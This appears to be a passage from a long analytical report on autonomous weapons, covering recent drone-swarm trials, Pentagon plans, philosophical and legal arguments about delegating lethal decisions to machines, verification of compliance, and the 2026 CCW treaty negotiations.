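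American trials are moving in this direction, though they still leave the last step to a person. According to RTVI, 27 companies are taking part in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to test swarms of autonomous drones. In a demonstration in Maryland, an Auterion operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each of five drones a different part of it. The drones then flew into its side carrying charges of chalk. Auterion had previewed Swarm Forge with a three-drone test in Florida. Meier concluded that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. A person chose the targets in both tests, but Meier acknowledges that a system could do the whole job without one.

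The US Army has also kept human authorisation in some of its trials. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, describes an August exercise at Fort Bragg in which a counter-drone turret fired only with a person's approval. The Army also plans to make "autonomous fires" a priority for fielding by fiscal 2028, which could mean robotic launchers that wait for orders or weapons that choose their own targets. What the Army fields will show whether it required approval at Fort Bragg as a matter of principle or only as a stage in testing.

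On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. An internal memo Vincent obtained sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. According to National Law Review, the president can create the command without new legislation, but Congress may need to vote on some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants. CSIS reports that the Pentagon gave its autonomous-warfare group $225 million when the group started in late 2025 and requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027.

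Despite its name, the command would deal with unmanned vehicles of all kinds, most of which do not need to select targets. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces rapidly, and the published plans do not remove the senior review of autonomous weapons. But the command would give a powerful officer a large budget and a reason to treat that review as an obstacle. That officer would also have the most to lose from a publicised accident, so the command might test more carefully than the separate drone offices do now.

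### Which limits would outlast better software

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is explicitly temporary, because Amodei's main objection is that the models aren't reliable enough. If a future Claude passed a demanding reliability test, only his demand for oversight would remain. His other exception is mass surveillance, which he opposes because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, and better software strengthens that objection. A supplier that wanted a lasting limit on autonomous weapons would need a reason that still applied when the models were reliable, and Anthropic has not given one.

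Ukraine would probably rely less on human confirmation too. It is fighting for survival against an enemy that has already given up confirmation on some drones, and it is itself testing drones that work without it. Confirmation is most likely to survive where it is easy to keep, as with fixed targets and reliable links, and to disappear first in the search for mobile launchers under heavy jamming. The British and American trials can't show what either army would do in those conditions.

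Soldiers also have reason to be careful for their own safety, because a drone that selects its own targets can attack its own side. Better image recognition would remove only part of this danger. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so correctly identifying a tank's model may not show which side it belongs to. An army could deal with this by keeping its own vehicles out of the search area, so the danger limits where it uses such drones more than whether it uses them.

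Civilian vehicles are harder to deal with in this way. When soldiers travel in ordinary vans, a lawful target may look the same from the air as a family leaving a village. Sharper cameras and more training pictures would not reveal the difference. To spare the family, an army would still need a person, or some other source of intelligence, to establish who was in the van.

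## Moral and legal arguments about restricting full autonomy

An army that needs a person to find out who is in a van has a good reason not to let drones attack vans on their own. That reason would disappear if software could do this just as well, but many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) listed unlawful killings, the erosion of accountability and a threat to human dignity among its concerns. Philosophers and lawyers have developed an argument from each of these. Supporters argue that robots could behave better than soldiers and keep soldiers out of danger.

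### The machine-judgment argument

One argument for restricting full autonomy is that the law of war calls for judgments that machines can't make. The UN human rights office raised the same doubt before the Geneva conference of November 2026, the Turkish news channel Anews reports.

1. An attacker must apply distinction and proportionality to every attack.
2. A machine cannot tell lawful targets from the people and objects that the law protects.

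Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, doubted that a robot could recognise when a soldier was wounded or about to surrender, or when a civilian had joined the fighting (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013).

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who taught law at the US Naval War College, object in *Out of the Loop* that sensors can do much more than spot a target. They can also measure its speed, work out what it is made of, listen to it and watch it for a long time. They add that even a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants at all may be lawful where there are no civilians, for instance against tanks in a remote desert. They also think machines may not be held to a higher legal standard than people, who make terrible mistakes even at close range. In 1994, for example, two American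 fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

Even in a desert with no civilians, a tank crew may try to surrender. But long-range missiles can't detect a surrender either, and armies use them lawfully, so the premise is too sweeping. Heyns himself thought a robot might comply with the law if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but not if it had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

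*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misread the rule of distinction. An honest mistake need not break the rule, whether a soldier or a machine makes it. But if an army knows that its drones often mistake buses for tanks and keeps using them, it can't call further mistakes of that kind honest.

3. A machine cannot judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

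This judgment compares two estimates, and software is much closer to making the one for civilian harm. Armies already have a procedure for that estimate, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the chance that people are in nearby buildings, and what the buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a weapon to do something similar. The result would still depend on a guess about who is in the buildings.

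Military advantage is harder for a machine to judge because it changes with the battle. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a strike that destroys a command post and kills five civilians. The strike brings a greater military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. They accept that machines are unlikely to make robust judgments of this kind soon.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think machines will never be able to make moral judgments, because moral reasoning can't be written down as rules. Erich Riesen, whose article on the Blog of the APA defends autonomous weapons, answers that AI systems may not be just lists of rules. He says we would have to find out by experiment whether they can reliably apply judgments that people made beforehand. He is right that modern recognition software is more than a list of rules, since it learns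 from examples. But to train software on proportionality, engineers would need a large set of past attacks labelled "excessive" or "not excessive", and experienced officers would disagree about many of the labels.

4. If the machine cannot judge proportionality, nobody judges it for the attacks that the machine chooses.

Schmitt and Thurnher's best reply is that a commander can make the judgment before launch. They suggest that valuing an enemy tank at one civilian life would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Suppose a commander sets that limit and a drone finds a tank with four civilians nearby, each with a 20% chance of dying in the attack. The expected harm is 0.8 deaths, so the drone may attack. With six civilians nearby, it would be 1.2, and the drone would have to hold back. If the tanks aren't worth any civilian lives that day, the commander doesn't launch. Völkerrechtsblog,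 a blog on international law, similarly argues that the "reasonable commander" standard applies to the human decision to deploy the weapon, and that nobody has to program a response to every possible situation.

However, a target's value can change during the attack. If 40 drones attack 40 tanks, the enemy may be in full retreat by the time 30 tanks are burning, and destroying the last ten may not justify a single civilian death. The remaining drones would still apply the limit on civilian deaths set before the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that the commander could change the limit by radio, or that the software could lower it for a tank driving away from the front. But jamming can block the radio signal, and the software can only adjust for changes that someone anticipated. The reply therefore works well for a short attack but less well the longer the drones keep searching.

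5. So armies cannot lawfully use autonomous weapons.

This conclusion is broader than the premises support. They justify keeping such weapons out of places where civilians are likely to be, and keeping their missions short. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the duty to take precautions already achieves part of this. It forbids an army to use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would harm fewer civilians, be as likely to succeed and not put its operator at significant risk. They warn that a total ban could force armies to use a human-controlled weapon even when it would do more harm. The precautions rule is sensible, but an army can follow it only if it knows how often each weapon errs, and at present it usually doesn't.

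### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow is concerned more with who is to blame if a machine does something terrible than with whether it will. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI detects the surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime.

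The machine in Sparrow's story is far more sophisticated than any present drone. It learns from experience and acts on something like its own beliefs and desires. He thinks existing weapons, including ones that find their own targets, raise no new problem of this kind.

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow considers it the least that people owe their enemies that someone answer for killing them. Killing them without this, in his view, treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that in some accidents nobody is at fault, much like the flood-damaged bridge that Simpson and Müller describe. He objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find a responsible person.

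If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, rejecting it because nobody could stand trial for the remaining deaths would seem odd. Sparrow answers that armies behave worse in war when nobody can prosecute war crimes, so the number of deaths would not stay low. That is plausible, but it makes part of his principle a prediction about how officers and engineers would act.

2. The programmer cannot fairly be blamed.

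If a company warns an army that its drones mistake snow-covered buses for missile launchers, and the army uses them in the snow anyway, then by Sparrow's reasoning the army has taken over responsibility from the company. If the machine keeps learning after delivery, it may do things its makers could neither predict nor control, and blaming the makers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

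Sparrow accepts that programmers can still be negligent. If they skipped a test that would have revealed the fault, they are to blame for skipping it. Heyns also considers making manufacturers pay under a rule like product liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. But he notes that so many people help to build such a weapon that perhaps none of them understands the whole. The victims would also have to sue in a foreign country, often with little money.

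3. The commander cannot fairly be blamed either.

An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks the same rule can cover today's weapons but becomes unfair as machines make more of their own choices. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who can act by themselves but can't bear full moral responsibility, and whose commanders don't fully control them.

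The usual reply is that the law already makes commanders answer for people they don't fully control. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable if he knew or should have known that a subordinate would commit a crime and did nothing to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. *Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. But the doctrine doesn't fit drones exactly. Heyns questions whether commanders would understand the software well enough to know what it might do. The doctrine also assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime and can be punished, neither of which can be true of a drone.

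It is simpler to hold the commander responsible for his own decision to launch. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an officer who approves an imprecise autonomous weapon for use in a city, where it is likely to do excessive harm, breaks the law himself. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers even supports this approach, since people rightly blame a commander for sending children into battle, whatever the children then do.

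The remaining cases are errors that careful testing could not have revealed. A commander who launches a well-tested drone is not to blame for such an error, but Sparrow allows rare accidents of this kind. If the error becomes common, later commanders know about it and are to blame for ignoring it. Frequent software updates weaken this answer, because each new version may bring new faults.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose another solution, "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do. This partly addresses Sparrow's worry about fairness, since nobody has to take the job. It could also lead to more testing, because a minister who might go to prison for a drone's mistakes would probably ask for it. But if the minister did everything right and the drone still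 killed the wrong people, punishing him would look like scapegoating.

4. The machine cannot be held responsible.

Few people dispute that no existing machine can be punished. Sparrow argues that punishing a machine would require it to suffer in a way that others can take seriously, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would count as a person. Sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

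5. So armies may not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow's argument requires a machine that decides enough for itself to excuse its commander but not enough to be guilty. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects this combination as incoherent. It argues that the machine's apparent decision is really the product of decisions by the people who programmed and deployed it. Sparrow would point to children as proof that the combination is possible. He may be right about some future machine, but a drone that ranks vehicles by a formula has far too little autonomy to excuse its commander.

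Sparrow also doesn't consider whether the state could be held responsible. A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when no individual has committed a crime, and it may have to pay compensation. Heyns suggests putting more weight on state responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal liability. Riesen would say that a state's responsibility isn't moral responsibility, because only the people in an organisation can be guilty, and the taxpayers who provided the money had done nothing wrong. Sparrow thinks relatives deserve to have an individual held responsible, and state compensation doesn't give them that.

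However, people had made every decision in that case, and nobody lost their career over it. Wars fought by people already have a wide responsibility gap in practice, and autonomous weapons should be compared with that record. Heyns proposes measures that might make the gap smaller than it is now. An army could name the responsible person before each use, install recording devices and review the footage of every killing. One-way drones would make the recording and review difficult.

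### The dignity argument

Some people think it is degrading for a machine to decide that someone should die, and a better machine or a clearer chain of command would not resolve their objection. Heyns raised it in 2013, and Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* did so in 2014. Heyns's concern extends to enemy fighters, whom an army may lawfully kill.

1. A human being must make the decision to kill a person and bear the moral weight of it.

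Heyns asks whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if doing so would save lives overall. If it is, he writes, no degree of technical competence can justify it. He observes that people let machines judge whether a tennis ball was out but not whether a defendant is guilty, and that courts around the world are reluctant to try defendants in their absence.

He also reports a legal version by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. Any death that results from an automated decision would then be arbitrary, and so unlawful. The treaty texts give this only modest support. One Hague convention requires fighters to have a person in command, but a drone unit would also have a commanding officer. The Martens clause appeals to the principle of humanity, but the two sides disagree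 about whether that principle rules out autonomous weapons. The moral claim doesn't depend on the legal one, though, since something can be wrong before any treaty forbids it.

2. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, no human being has made that decision.

Artillery is the most awkward comparison for the dignity argument. An officer who shells a trench decides to kill whoever is in it, without knowing who they are or how many. A bomber crew several kilometres up is in much the same position. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim individually, shelling and bombing violate it too, as does much of modern war. If it requires only that a person decide to attack a group of enemies, an officer who sends drones against the soldiers in a marked area meets that requirement.

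A defender of the argument can answer that a shell falls where the officer aimed it, while a drone examines the people in the area and selects some of them as targets. It may well seem worse to die because software matched you to a pattern. But the ability to select targets would also let a drone spare the medic in the trench, whom the shell would kill along with everyone else.

Mines give the argument's supporters a better comparison, because nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on one. Sparrow thinks this is partly why anti-personnel mines are immoral. Many states have banned them, though mostly because they keep killing civilians long after the fighting ends. Anti-tank mines also kill without any decision about the victim, and few people call them an insult to the dignity of tank crews.

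3. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons to kill people.

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow concluded that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than many critics believe, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. His argument depends on the claim that using them fails to show enemy fighters the respect that is possible with accepted weapons. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and respect*, calls this difference "illusory". The response seems at least partly right, since artillery is an accepted weapon that also kills at a distance. That leaves a narrower objection to using software to select who will live and who will die.

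### The argument against restriction

The best-known argument for autonomous weapons starts from the failings of soldiers and comes mainly from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded. Strawser's argument for them, based on the safety of troops, doesn't depend on robots behaving better than people.

1. Fear, anger and inexperience lead soldiers to break the law of war.

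Hardly anyone denies that human soldiers commit war crimes. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin lists causes such as revenge for dead friends, poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. He cites a 2006 study of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

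2. Robots without these weaknesses could obey the law better.

A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can hold its fire while a target is uncertain. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people and combine more information faster. They would not get angry, and they would not distort evidence to fit existing beliefs, as the crew of the Vincennes apparently did. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report any crimes they saw, which might discourage people from committing them.

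Critics reply that a machine without anger also has no compassion. Human Rights Watch has warned that a dictator could use robots against his own people without fearing that they would change sides. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that emotions have caused massacres as well as prevented them. Both points are true. Robots might reduce the killings that soldiers commit against orders, but they would probably make it easier for governments to carry out the killings they order.

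The evidence needed to support Arkin's claim doesn't yet exist. A fair test would compare robots with the people they would replace, against an enemy trying to deceive both, and would count civilians killed by mistake as well as those killed on purpose. The 2006 study covered deliberate mistreatment, not mistakes. Arkin had only a prototype that he had tested in simulation, and he described the work as "baby-steps". He thought robots could eventually do better than people in narrow situations during wars between states, "but not soon and not easily".

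The evidence since then is mostly about recognition software, which often fails in new conditions. That is a problem for Arkin because a robot can obey a rule against attacking hospitals only if it can recognise a hospital. The advantages he claims for robots are also greatest where recognition is hardest. Frightened young soldiers are most dangerous to civilians at close quarters in towns, where it would also be hardest for a machine to distinguish fighters from civilians. An officer who picks missile targets from a distant headquarters does not fear for his life, so a robot's lack of fear would offer little advantage there.

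The pilot of a remotely controlled drone also has no need to shoot first, since he loses only the drone if he waits too long. Part of Arkin's case therefore supports removing soldiers from the battlefield, which armies can do while still having people decide whether to fire.

3. Commanders should not expose their troops to needless risk, and autonomous weapons would reduce that risk.

Strawser defended remotely piloted drones in 2010 with what he called the principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that an army fighting for a just cause has a duty to use a drone in place of a crewed aircraft if it can do so without losing significant capability. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) explains that he saw drones as another step in a long history of moving soldiers farther from their enemies. Artillery and cruise missiles do the same, and most people accept them.

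Heyns objects that when one side faces no danger, the result may be closer to one-sided killing than to war. Strawser's principle doesn't require a fair fight, and it applies only to the side with a just cause. But almost every government believes its cause is just, so in practice almost all of them would rely on a rule meant only for just armies.

Strawser did not extend his argument to autonomous weapons because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override the principle. Riesen himself raises a simpler problem. A pilot who controls a drone from a bunker in Nevada is already safe, so letting the drone choose its own targets wouldn't make her noticeably safer. The principle has more force in Ukraine, where many pilots work close to the front and the enemy hunts for them. If one person could launch ten drones and leave, fewer people would have to work near the front.

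Riesen tries to defend the argument by including psychological and moral risk. Killing can leave even a distant pilot with trauma and guilt, and with autonomous weapons fewer people would make life-and-death decisions. Designers, testers and regulators would share the blame for a mistake. He thinks this is better even if the total blame stays the same, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100.

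The comparison with pain leaves out that blame gives people a reason to prevent wrong strikes, and that reason is weaker for someone who expects to carry a hundredth of the guilt. Riesen says that spreading responsibility won't change how the machine behaves. That is true once it has left the factory, but spreading responsibility could change how carefully people build it, test it and decide to launch it. Riesen also disagrees with Heyns, who thinks someone must feel the burden of each death. Riesen regards sparing people that burden as one of the main benefits.

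4. So states should not ban autonomous weapons.

Riesen draws a limited version of this conclusion. He thinks states should continue research but use the weapons only once they meet his standard of doing no worse than piloted drones. Arkin is more cautious than people who cite him sometimes suggest. He opposed an immediate ban as premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. Heyns also asked for national moratoria, so in 2013 the two men wanted much the same thing from governments, despite disagreeing in principle.

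### If the machines never made a mistake

Suppose a drone could recognise every surrender, weigh civilian harm as well as the wisest commander, and never break down. The machine-judgment argument would fail, because it depends on machines being unable to do such things. The responsibility gap would lose most of its importance, since there would be no wrongful deaths to explain and the commander could answer for the lawful ones. The gap would shrink well before drones became this capable, because the commander is responsible for deciding when to use a drone whose errors are rare and predictable.

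Arkin's claim would be true of such a machine, so he needs evidence that one is possible. Strawser's principle requires only that the new weapon do the job about as well as the old one. But even a perfect drone would hardly make the pilot in Nevada any safer.

The dignity argument would still stand, and so would Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's claim that a machine can't act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. But a guided missile doesn't act for reasons either, which poses much the same problem for this claim as artillery does for the dignity argument.

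Even a perfect machine might lack mercy. The law allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters in many situations, but it doesn't require them to kill everyone they can. The poet Robert Graves recalled that in the First World War he once had a German soldier in his sights while the man was taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he gave the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Soldiers do show mercy, but not very dependably, and a designer could in principle program a drone to spare more people than Graves and his sergeant did. The drone would still be following a policy someone wrote in an office, rather than a soldier choosing to spare a person in front of him, and whether that difference matters is close to the centre of the disagreement.

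Keeping people in charge could also lead to more deaths. If soldiers capturing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake and perfect drones would kill none, a strict version of the dignity argument would let the ten civilians die so that a human could decide to kill the enemy fighters. Heyns calls dignity an overriding consideration, so he seems committed to this conclusion, which would be hard to explain to the civilians' families. A more moderate version would count the loss of dignity as one harm among others and require a human decision where this would cause few extra deaths.

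Either version applies only to killing people, so it gives no reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles or a drone that sinks crewless boats. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Tanks are hard to classify under such a rule, because a drone that hunts them targets a machine but will usually kill the three or four people inside.

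## Strategic arguments and the treaty talks

A government that accepts every moral objection to autonomous weapons may still keep them, because its rivals might keep theirs. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, listed three strategic dangers in a 2023 resolution: an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records 164 votes in favour and five against. The large vote shows that governments are worried, but it doesn't prove them right, and the evidence for each danger is uneven.

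### The strategic case for restriction

Suppose two rival states are developing similar drones, and each can test its drone for two years or rush it into the field after six months. Each would most like to rush while the other tests, and would least like to test while the other rushes. Each therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both field badly tested drones, even though both would prefer both testing to both rushing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to test would solve it if each side could check that the other was complying.

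American policy shows some signs of this pressure. Memorandum 11 mentions competitors' autonomous weapons in arguing for fewer barriers, and the Pentagon has made cuts to the office that oversees operational tests. But those cuts affected weapons of every kind, and no public evidence shows that fear of a rival made the Pentagon skip a particular test.

Wanting a reliable weapon doesn't guarantee getting one. This weakens the usual reply that armies don't want weapons that fail, so there is no dilemma if a government would rather test its drones even when its rival rushes. American submarines went to war in 1941 with a torpedo that the Navy had hardly ever tested with a live warhead. It ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the Navy took nearly two years to fix it. The Navy had limited testing to save money, not to keep up with a rival, but the case shows how long a fault can last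 even when it endangers a military's own people. An army has less reason to look for faults that harm only foreign civilians.

Some argue that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war because leaders will use force more readily if they risk fewer soldiers. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya didn't amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits a president's power to wage war, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. However, uncrewed weapons can also make it easier for leaders to avoid escalation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. In RAND's wargame, players found uncrewed vehicles easy to attack, but nobody died until someone sank a crewed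 submarine.

People controlled the weapons in the Libyan and Iranian cases. RAND's game included autonomous systems, but players might have found remotely piloted vehicles just as easy to attack. All three cases are therefore better evidence about keeping soldiers out of danger than about letting weapons select their own targets. Replacing a remote pilot with software does little more to protect soldiers. It matters more when a government is short of operators, because the software could let it start an operation it couldn't otherwise staff.

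Armed groups already use drones. Thirteen homemade drones carrying small bombs attacked Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 by flying to preset coordinates. They didn't select targets, but anyone can buy the computer boards and image-recognition programs that would let them do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons that attack people, and that criminals may use them too.

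A treaty between states wouldn't stop an armed group from loading free software onto a cheap drone. It could still keep such groups from getting better weapons, since many of them get their arms from governments or by capture. The treaty would have the most effect on weapons that are hard to build, such as large swarms, and the least on crude ones that would be good enough for a terrorist.

### The strategic case against it

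The main argument against restriction is that a state that gives up autonomous weapons may lose to one that doesn't, which is the worst outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines for a similar reason. They feared Russia, which had never joined it. Governments can evidently accept a one-sided limit for decades and then drop it when an attack seems likely.

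How much a state would lose depends on what the treaty forbids. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would cover ships' anti-missile guns, and few navies would accept that. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would still let a state use autonomous drones against tanks, radars and missiles, but its army could not use them against infantry attacking on foot.

Jamming makes the loss greater. If an enemy cuts the radio link, an army that requires an operator for every attack may have to give up the attack. Fibre-optic cables and target lock let a person choose the target despite jamming. Neither works well for finding mobile launchers far behind the front, so jamming creates a real military need for autonomy in missions like that one, but not in every attack.

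Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia, the United States and other governments argued that existing law is enough. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, described the opposing view that current law leaves gaps in accountability because it puts duties on states and individuals but not on machines.

The gap in accountability may be smaller than it sounds, since a commander answers for her decision to launch. The better reason for new rules is that the existing ones are general. They require "feasible" precautions but don't specify how long a drone may search, how an army must test it or whether it may attack people. One government could let its drones search a town for six hours while another allowed ten minutes in a desert, and both could be applying the same law honestly. A new treaty that only repeats the general rules won't remove that difference,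 and Russia and the United States will be right to say it adds little.

### Whether anyone could check

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellites, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether an operator must select its targets. Even if they examine the drone and find that a person must select each one, a soldier can later install software that searches for targets by itself, then restore the old version before the next visit. The hardware stays the same, and the soldier may only need to change a single setting.

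Inspectors could record a hash of the approved software, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if any part of the program changes. They could then detect altered software on any drone they examined later, but an army with a million drones could keep the altered ones elsewhere. Inspectors would also need to study the original program to know what it does, and governments guard such programs closely. In September 2026, for example, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

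Attack logs are more promising because they record what a weapon did. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each attack, including the sensor images and the operator's commands, and seal it with a hash. An army could give the hash to an international body immediately without revealing anything about its tactics. If inspectors later asked about an attack, the army would have to produce a record that matched the hash.

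Inspectors wouldn't need to open every record. If 1% of a state's attacks broke the rule, checking 300 logs at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This works only if the list of attacks is complete and the logs are genuine. An army could leave out its autonomous attacks, or have software press "approve" and record it as a person's decision. Even a genuine log doesn't show whether the person who pressed the button had time to look at the target. And when the enemy jams a one-way drone, whatever it recorded after the link failed is lost with it.

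Inspections after incidents could catch some of this cheating. Investigators can learn a good deal from wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia from the lack of antennas on Russian drones. Finding an antenna would have been much less informative, because a drone can carry a radio without using it. The attacked state usually holds the wreckage and wants to blame the attacker, so an independent laboratory would have to examine it. The attacker holds the control-station records and can refuse to hand them over.

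Together, these methods could expose a state that routinely broke the rules, but probably not one that secretly prepared to switch its drones to autonomous mode when war began, which may be the violation rivals fear most. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a treaty with no way to check compliance, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A treaty without good verification can still influence states that care about their reputation, but it can't reassure a government that thinks its rival is cheating.

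### Blinding lasers and landmines

Supporters of a treaty often compare autonomous weapons with blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. States adopted the ban by consensus, in a CCW protocol that the United States, Russia and China all later joined. At the time, a Chinese company was already offering such a laser for sale.

The comparison with blinding lasers is encouraging about timing but weak in other ways. The protocol forbids only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions. Armies gave up little because they could keep the lasers they valued, which measure distances, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle people. Autonomy, by contrast, can improve almost any drone, missile or ship, and armies were already using it by 2026. It is also easier to tell what a laser was designed to do than how a drone's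 software will behave in the future.

Anti-personnel mines are a better comparison in one respect, because they also explode without anyone choosing the victim. In 1996 CCW states agreed only to restrict them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside the CCW, and they finished the treaty about 14 months later, in 1997. Around 160 states belong to it, and they have destroyed tens of millions of mines.

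But mines are physical objects that inspectors can count and watch being destroyed. Their harm was also obvious by the 1990s, when many countries each had thousands of people who had lost limbs to them. Autonomous weapons have hardly any confirmed victims, partly because it is hard to establish what the software did. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and its members have found it hard to keep in a major war. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a state leave while it is at war.

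### Banning some weapons and regulating others

Most current treaty proposals would ban the autonomous weapons that states consider unacceptable and set conditions for using the rest. This approach avoids treating a ship's gun like a drone that hunts people, but its effect would depend heavily on which weapons are banned.

The ICRC's version would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, and autonomous weapons that attack people. Its proposed wording for the second ban covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon of this kind wouldn't seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or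 surrendering.

The ICRC would let states use other autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. An object can also become a lawful target through its use, like a civilian bus carrying soldiers. The ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from attacking the bus because the soldiers may get out before the strike, which would make the bus protected again. Attacking it with a weapon that a person aims would remain lawful while the soldiers are aboard.

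This version makes tanks easy to classify, because the drone is looking for a tank, even though the attack will probably kill the crew. It also rules out attacks on vans, because recognition software can't tell who is inside. An army would object that an enemy could escape its autonomous drones by travelling in vans or on foot. This is a real disadvantage, which the ICRC accepts in order to protect civilians. Some protected vehicles could still be attacked under the rule, because an armoured ambulance may look much like other armoured vehicles.

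### The expert group's text of September 2026

The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations, and any party can attend. According to UN (2025), its 2023 mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

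In den Bosch gave the group a draft, known as the rolling text, which he kept revising. The December version, in CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Britain, Germany, Australia and Brazil among the states that had supported this phrase. The American delegation reportedly disliked the term "human control" and in March 2026 suggested "good faith human judgment and care". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft when the March session began and over 70 when it ended.

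The draft for the last session, in late August and early September, still required "human judgement and control". The ICRC noted that four subparagraphs explained how to exercise them. Human Rights Watch (2026) said these measures included the ability to deactivate the weapon and assurances that only a human could change its targets and mission limits. The organization also asked for wording that tied "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

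The wording then moved the other way. In a UN transcript of the final day, Türkiye's delegation refers to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. In den Bosch used the same order when he presented the adopted report a week later. In this order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government could argue that limits built into the software provide the control and that an officer supplies the human judgment when she launches the weapon. Türkiye stated that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control.

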